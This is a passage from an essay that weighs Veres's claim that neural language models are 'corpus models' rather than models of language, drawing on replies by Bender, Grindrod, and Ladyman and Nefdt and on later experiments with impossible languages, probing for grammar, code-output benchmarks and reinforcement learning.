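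Developers usually say that such filtering selects for quality. Veres found the phrase "high-quality" 33 times in the paper that introduced the Pile, a large training collection, but no explicit definition of it. In practice the standard is often Wikipedia. One method scores each web page by its perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. A page has a perplexity of 20 if the model gives each word a probability of 1/20, and 500 if it gives each word a probability of 1/500. The filter treats a page that scores 20 as better than one that scores 500 because its text is more like Wikipedia's.

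Veres thinks this is awkward for people like Norvig, who defend statistical models by arguing that linguists should study language as people use it, noise included. Someone who believes that has no obvious reason to throw out badly written pages. Veres writes that if the filter keeps whatever resembles edited, grammatical prose, we may be "smuggling grammaticality in by the back door".

This is a fair point against Norvig, though the filter selects a style of writing, which isn't quite the same as grammaticality. Developers also remove repeated boilerplate, such as cookie notices, even though it is grammatical. A page in a regional dialect may strictly follow the rules of that dialect and still look nothing like Wikipedia. A developer who filters because customers want tidy prose also isn't contradicting any theory of language.

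The other reason for the name is bias. Veres holds that people can say and write biased things, but that a natural language is not itself biased. If a model associates nurses with women, the association comes from its training texts rather than from English, in which "the nurse finished his shift" is as good a sentence as "the nurse finished her shift". People would expect a corpus model to be biased, though they may be surprised to hear that a language model is.

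The name "corpus model" is useful in practice because it points users to the corpus when they look for the source of a problem. But this doesn't show that the models fail to model a language. A child who grows up in Bergen learns the Norwegian spoken there, and nobody concludes that the child has learned a corpus instead of a language.

### Who took up the name, and what they did with it

In *ChatGP-why*, the talk with the Thai library, Bender introduces language models with the note "Better term: 'corpus model'" and credits Veres. She recommends the term again in a 2024 talk, *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, where she explains that such a model captures the distribution of word forms in text, which gives it clues to similarity of meaning but "nothing like understanding". Bender thus uses the term in an argument about meaning, although Veres used it in an argument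 about grammar. She doesn't mention the code argument in either passage, though she might well like it, since she describes her years of building rule-based grammars in software in the 2024 talk.

Bender doesn't seem to use the term regularly. In her February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), she speaks of "language models" and "synthetic text extruding machines".

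In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) try to define "large language model", a term they think researchers use too loosely. They cite Veres in a footnote to explain why their definition refers to "text" and not "language", but they keep the term "large language model". Under their definition, the model has to model text and be able to generate it, its training data has to be large, and people have to use what it has learned for other tasks. For English, they suggest at least a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. Even an old n-gram model qualifies if its corpus is big enough. They also note that training data typically includes computer code, but say this isn't the focus of their definition.

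Ladyman and Nefdt discuss Veres at greater length, but they mistake his argument about the code that networks write for one about the code that networks are built from. They call the argument innovative, then set it aside to concentrate on the name "corpus model".

Grindrod's *Modelling Language* (2024) gives the most direct reply to the name. One of his objections is that training doesn't end with the corpus. Developers then train the model on questions that people have answered, or on people's ratings of its output, so the finished model no longer reflects only the original texts. Ladyman and Nefdt make the same objection to Veres's statement that the data is a model's "only resource for learning", and add that some models can now look things up online. A defender of the name could reply that answers and ratings are data too, though calling at least the ratings part of a "corpus" stretches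 the word quite a lot.

Grindrod also objects that a perfect model of a corpus would just reproduce it word for word. Developers call this overfitting and work to prevent it. They test models on texts outside the training data, and for GPT-3 they used weight decay, a technique that discourages very large parameter values. A model that could only reproduce its corpus would be like Norvig's table of handshakes, which doesn't cover a tenth justice.

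This argument works against people who compare language models to compressed files, but less well against Veres. He never says that the models merely repeat their training text, and he credits them with "intricate statistical generalisations". A model can generalise beyond its sample and still get its character from that sample, so we need to know what it generalises to.

### Rival answers

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that a language model generalises to a variety of language. They define a variety as a population of texts distinguished by who produced them, in what setting and when. It can be as broad as English or as narrow as one politician's speeches. A corpus is a sample from such a population and may represent it poorly. They write that a few conversations and emails from Great Britain do represent British English,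 "just not very well".

Grieve and colleagues think of a language model as representing the variety of language its training texts come from, much as a poll of a thousand voters represents the electorate. This view accounts for both of Veres's observations. Models trained on different texts behave differently because the texts come from different varieties, and a filter based on Wikipedia moves the model towards edited prose. Bias can result when the corpus is a poor sample of the variety that people want to model. Trott's *What "language" is a language model a model of?* gives the mild example of a model trained only on American English, which is less likely to understand "boot" as the British word for a car's trunk.

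It is hard to say what population a language model's training corpus represents. If developers take whatever a web crawler finds, filter it and add some books and computer code, they haven't sampled any population they had in mind. Grieve and colleagues say that every corpus represents at least the smallest variety of language that includes all of it. For a collection like this one, we may be unable to describe that variety except by listing what is in the corpus, and then "corpus model" seems the more accurate name.

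*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) agrees with Veres that the models "do not model language but texts", but suggests calling them "cognitive models". Early developers chose the name "language models" because they hoped to model language, and developers now hope to model human thinking. It seems better to name a system after its data, as "corpus model" does, than after its developers' hopes.

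Grindrod argues that the models represent a public language. Chomsky distinguishes the I-language, the knowledge inside a speaker's head, from the E-language, language as something external, and thinks linguists should study only the first. He objects to studying E-languages partly because their borders are arbitrary, since some dialects of German are very close to dialects we call Dutch. Grindrod replies that economists who study wages in the North of England also have to draw an arbitrary border, and their work is still scientific. He thinks of a public language as a set of conventions. Conventions belong to groups and have to show up in what people say, so a record of what huge numbers of people have written is a sensible place to look for them.

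Grindrod argues that language models can serve as scientific models, but he doesn't claim that they are theories. A scientific model, in his sense, is something researchers study in place of the real thing, as ecologists use equations to study predators and prey. Researchers still have to establish which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the language, and how closely. Grindrod admits that this will take a lot of work.

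Ladyman and Nefdt argue that the models capture some of the "modal structure" of language, which is roughly the pattern of what is possible in it and what would happen if things were different. A scientific model can do this without showing any mechanism. Kepler's model of the solar system contains no forces, but it correctly implies that Venus shows a full set of phases, because Venus orbits closer to the Sun than Earth does. Similarly, people could measure temperature precisely decades before they had a successful theory of what temperature is.

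Part of Ladyman and Nefdt's evidence is a 2016 experiment in which a network predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time, and 82% of the time when as many as four misleading nouns came between the subject and the verb. The network was trained on this specific task, so the result is weak evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text. They also cite later work on BERT, which learned by predicting text and developed components that respond to particular grammatical relations. They place language models "somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the solar system".

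Veres's title depends on the premise that a model of language has to explain why some strings are well formed. Ladyman and Nefdt deny that a scientific model has to explain such things, and Grindrod leaves explanation to theories. In their sense of "model", a network that reliably writes valid Python is a model of Python, even though it doesn't explain why the strings are valid. If they are right, Veres would have to change his title, but he could keep his argument about code.

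Unfortunately, Ladyman and Nefdt set the code argument aside, though Python would be a good test of their own view. Its rules are known, so researchers could measure how much of the pattern a network has captured.

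## What later experiments show about the paper's factual claims

Since 2022, researchers have trained neural networks on languages whose rules the researchers wrote, so they can check exactly what the networks learn. Their results bear on three factual claims in Veres's paper: that neural networks are "universal mimics", that they don't learn the grammar of code, and that their knowledge of what code does is "either absent or very limited".

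### Impossible languages

If a network learned every language equally well, its success at English would tell us nothing about English. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT and similar programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this. They rewrote an English corpus in ways that they took to be clearly impossible for a human language, and trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on each version, five times with different random starting points. The versions included:

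- random shuffles, with a new word order for every sentence
- fixed shuffles, where all sentences of the same length get the same scrambled order
- reversals of the whole sentence, or of the part after a marker
- counting languages, where the verb loses its ending and a marker for singular or plural appears four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S"

Unscrambled English always had the lowest perplexity, and the random shuffles had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles. The reversed and counting languages came close to their controls, which contained the same markers in a more natural arrangement. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, ran similar tests on GPT-2 and got perplexities of about 23 for English, 37 for a fixed shuffle and 43 for random shuffles.

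Part of the result for random shuffles would hold for any learner. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so a random order can add up to about 22 bits of unpredictability, or 2.2 bits per word, which can multiply the perplexity by as much as 4.5. A fixed shuffle or a reversal adds no unpredictability, because each scrambled sentence corresponds to exactly one original. A perfect learner would find these languages as predictable as English, so any difference in perplexity between them and English comes from GPT-2.

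Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, also set the random shuffles aside because they contain no order to learn. They add that a fixed shuffle creates a different scrambled language for each sentence length, and that several such languages are unsurprisingly harder to learn than one. In their view, GPT-2 fails as a model of human learning because it learned the other impossible languages almost as well as English. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who worked on the original experiment, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that every variant was harder than English. Both descriptions are accurate, because some of the differences were consistent but very small.

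Futrell and Mahowald also doubt that people meet the standard. In a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Defenders of innate grammar cite the same experiment, because the participants used different brain regions for the two versions.

Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, objects that the most significant comparison has a confound. The controls for the counting languages put the marker directly after the verb, and a learner can master that rule without knowing anything about phrases. GPT-2 may therefore prefer the control because the marker is closer to the verb.

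The result for English also doesn't carry over well to other languages. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, trained a small network on English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew. Swapping the first and third words of every sentence made all four languages easier to learn. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) used GPT-2 to test six alterations in each of nine languages. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, when about 27 would be expected by chance.

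That count treats a tiny difference the same as a large one, and many of the learning curves nearly coincide. The training setup also differed from the original, and Ziv, Lan and Chemla admit that this could have changed the results. Their comparison across languages is harder to dismiss. GPT-2's perplexity was higher on real Russian and real Italian than on every impossible version of the other seven languages, so perplexity doesn't separate languages that people can learn from ones they can't.

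Two experiments from 2026 help to explain the mixed results. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, built languages in which nearby symbols are no help in predicting the next one. They call a language k-antilocal if

I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for all n ≤ k

Here W is the next symbol, Cₙ is the n symbols before it, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If k is 3, the last three symbols are useless for predicting the next one, and a learner has to look further back. To make such a language, the researchers generated several patterned sequences and combined them by taking one symbol from each in turn. The control language contained the same sequences placed end to end.

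GPT-2 learned all of these languages almost perfectly for every k from 1 to 8, with a prediction error within 1% of the theoretical minimum. But it took longer to learn the woven languages, and the delay generally grew with k. A different kind of network, which fills in missing symbols instead of predicting the next one, showed no such delay. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater note in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?* (2026) that claims about a bias toward human languages have mostly rested on how efficiently the networks learn.

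Jia and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Moving the marker four words away from the verb raised GPT-2's perplexity by 33%, but raised that of Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters, by only 1.2%. Partial reversal raised the larger model's perplexity by 2.9%, and a fixed shuffle raised it by 17%. Random shuffles still raised it by 39%, as we would expect if the extra unpredictability is real. However, these larger models had already trained on trillions of words of ordinary text and were only fine-tuned on the altered English. They were learning a new way to write a language they had already learned, which is much easier than learning one from nothing.

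"Universal mimics" is therefore an exaggeration for small networks trained from scratch, and closer to the truth for large ones. This barely weakens Veres's argument, which depends only on networks succeeding at both English and Python. The experiments even support his argument slightly. GPT-2 has trouble learning English shuffled in a fixed way, although the shuffle follows rules as strict as Python's, but it easily learns fully reversed English. The distance between related words seems to matter more than whether the language has rules. If so, a network's success at English is poor evidence about rules, but it may tell us something about distance. Futrell and Mahowald think the models are useful to linguists here, because related words in human languages also tend to be close together.

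### Grammar inside the network

Veres writes that a programming language has an exact grammar "which is, by hypothesis, not learned" by the model. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested a similar claim in *Physics of Language Models*, using artificial grammars of the same kind as the seven-rule one for dogs and cats. These grammars had more layers and could produce strings hundreds of symbols long. GPT-style models trained on the strings alone learned to produce valid ones.

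They then trained a simple classifier to read grammatical categories from the models' internal activity. In "the dog chased the cat", the categories above "cat" are noun, noun phrase, verb phrase and sentence. The classifier could recover the corresponding categories for the artificial strings, although the models' training data contained no category labels.

According to *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), this and related work shows that transformers, the type of network behind GPT, approximately carry out the inside algorithm. This is a standard method for working out the probability of a string under a grammar. For each stretch of the string, from position i to position j, it calculates the probability that a category A produces exactly that stretch:

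P(A, i, j) = Σ p(A → B C) · P(B, i, k) · P(C, k+1, j)

The sum runs over every rule that splits A into two parts and every place k where the split could fall. With the probabilities from the earlier example, a noun phrase produces "the dog" with probability 0.6 and "the cat" with probability 0.4. A verb phrase produces "chased the cat" with probability 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.32. The sentence has probability 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.192, the same as before, but the algorithm computes it from the bottom up, without listing every possible derivation.

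Each step of the inside algorithm applies a rule of the grammar. A network that ran the algorithm exactly would be implementational in Pinker and Prince's sense, and one that approximates the algorithm is fairly close to that.

Veres objects to probing because a structure we can read off a network may play no part in what the network does. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the structure and see what happens. Kallini and colleagues did this with the verb markers. They gave a network two sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, then copied part of the network's internal activity for the plural opening into its processing of the singular one. If the network then predicted the plural marker, the copied activity must have carried the subject's number.

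In the early layers, copying the activity at the subject was enough. In later layers, the information had moved to the last word before the marker. The network trained on the control language did this almost perfectly after about 1,500 training steps. The networks trained on the counting languages reached the same solution but took longer. These networks use a representation of the subject's number. That is only a small part of a grammar, and Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that the parses inside language models can be wrong.

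The evidence suggests an implementational system for artificial grammars. This makes Veres's hypothesis hard to keep as a default, though it doesn't show that a commercial model contains the grammar of Python. If one mechanism handles both code and English, as Veres assumed, and it learns grammars from code, it probably learns one from English too.

Finding that a network applies rules would not support the view Veres was attacking, because such a network is no argument against rules. Futrell and Mahowald say that if language models were found to have learned the formal structures of generative linguistics, that would be "a striking victory for generativism".

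### What a program does

Veres's paper takes its evidence on the meaning of code from 2021, and at the time that evidence looked bad for the models. On the introductory problems in APPS, the best model passed about 15% of the individual tests, but it passed every test on only 3.9% of the problems. It fully solved none of the competition problems. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems from OpenAI, an ordinary GPT-3 model solved none, and Codex, a version trained further on code, solved 28.8%. One incorrect solution was a test for prime numbers that counted 1 as prime.

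OpenAI also asked Codex to combine simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing the vowels. Its success rate fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each extra step. If the rate halves each time, a model that succeeds 80% of the time on one step would succeed 10% of the time on four. A human programmer who can do each step can usually do them one after the other.

Jacob Austin and colleagues tested understanding more directly by showing a model a program and asking for its output. The model was right 16.4% of the time on a single test and 8.6% of the time when it had to get two tests right for the same program. The second figure rose to 10.2% when the model saw example inputs and outputs instead of the code. Veres concluded that the model relied on familiar patterns and not on what the code meant, which was a reasonable conclusion about that model.

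The paper's claim about neural networks didn't hold for long. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a network on programs that move a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text showed a few examples of the grid at the start and at the end, but never in between. As training went on, a probe could read the intermediate states from the network's internal activity more and more accurately, so the network appeared to track what the program did.

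A good enough probe might compute the robot's movements itself, using only the commands. Jin and Rinard tested for this by changing what the commands meant, so that "move", for instance, might mean "turn right", and training a new probe to read the states that would result. If the original probe had been computing the movements itself, the new one should have been equally accurate, but it was less accurate. The original meanings were therefore represented in the network. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that examples of starting and finishing grids give the network more information than the programs alone in their Java example.

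Larger models also got better at predicting what programs do. Gu and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, asked models for the outputs of 800 short Python functions, and GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time when it could reason in writing first. The functions were not the ones from 2021, so the scores aren't directly comparable. In 2025 Meta trained a model called CWM partly on records of running programs, which list the values of the variables after each line. Take this program:

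```
x = 3
for i in range(2):
    x = x * 2 + i
```

Such a record shows x going from 3 to 6 to 13. A model that writes out these steps only has to do one small calculation at a time.

A model that gets the output of a short function right four times out of five has a useful grasp of what code does, though this doesn't settle whether it understands code as a programmer does. The claim that its knowledge is absent or very limited no longer holds. Later models have overtaken that claim, much as later neural networks overtook the criticisms in *Perceptrons*, an example Veres himself uses.

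### Learning from more than text

Part of the improvement comes from a change in training. Veres's claim that a model learns only from its data was close to true when he wrote it, but developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check. For example, the model writes a program, the computer runs it against tests, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write a correct solution for the model to imitate. The test results provide information about what the program does, which Bender and Koller's imaginary Java model lacked.

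In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised a model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. This stage of training used no worked solutions from people.

The name "corpus model" fits reinforcement learning even less well than it fits training on the ratings and human-written answers that Grindrod mentioned, which people produced and developers collected. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, which depend on what it has learned so far, so there is no fixed collection of text for it to be a model of.

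However, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given a great many attempts. If this is typical, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, and those abilities came from the corpus. The result concerns the models and training methods of 2025 and may not hold for longer training on harder tasks.

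"Corpus model" still seems a fair name for a language model after the first stage of training, but it leaves out too much to describe the finished product.

None of this progress refutes the indirect proof, which starts from the networks' success at code. Better models only make that premise more secure.

For the same reason, we can't use the proof to predict what AI will be unable to do. The proof concerns what we can learn about a language from a network's success, so it would hold even for a network that wrote perfect software. Veres concluded that neural networks had not revolutionized our understanding of human cognition, and that could remain true however capable they become.
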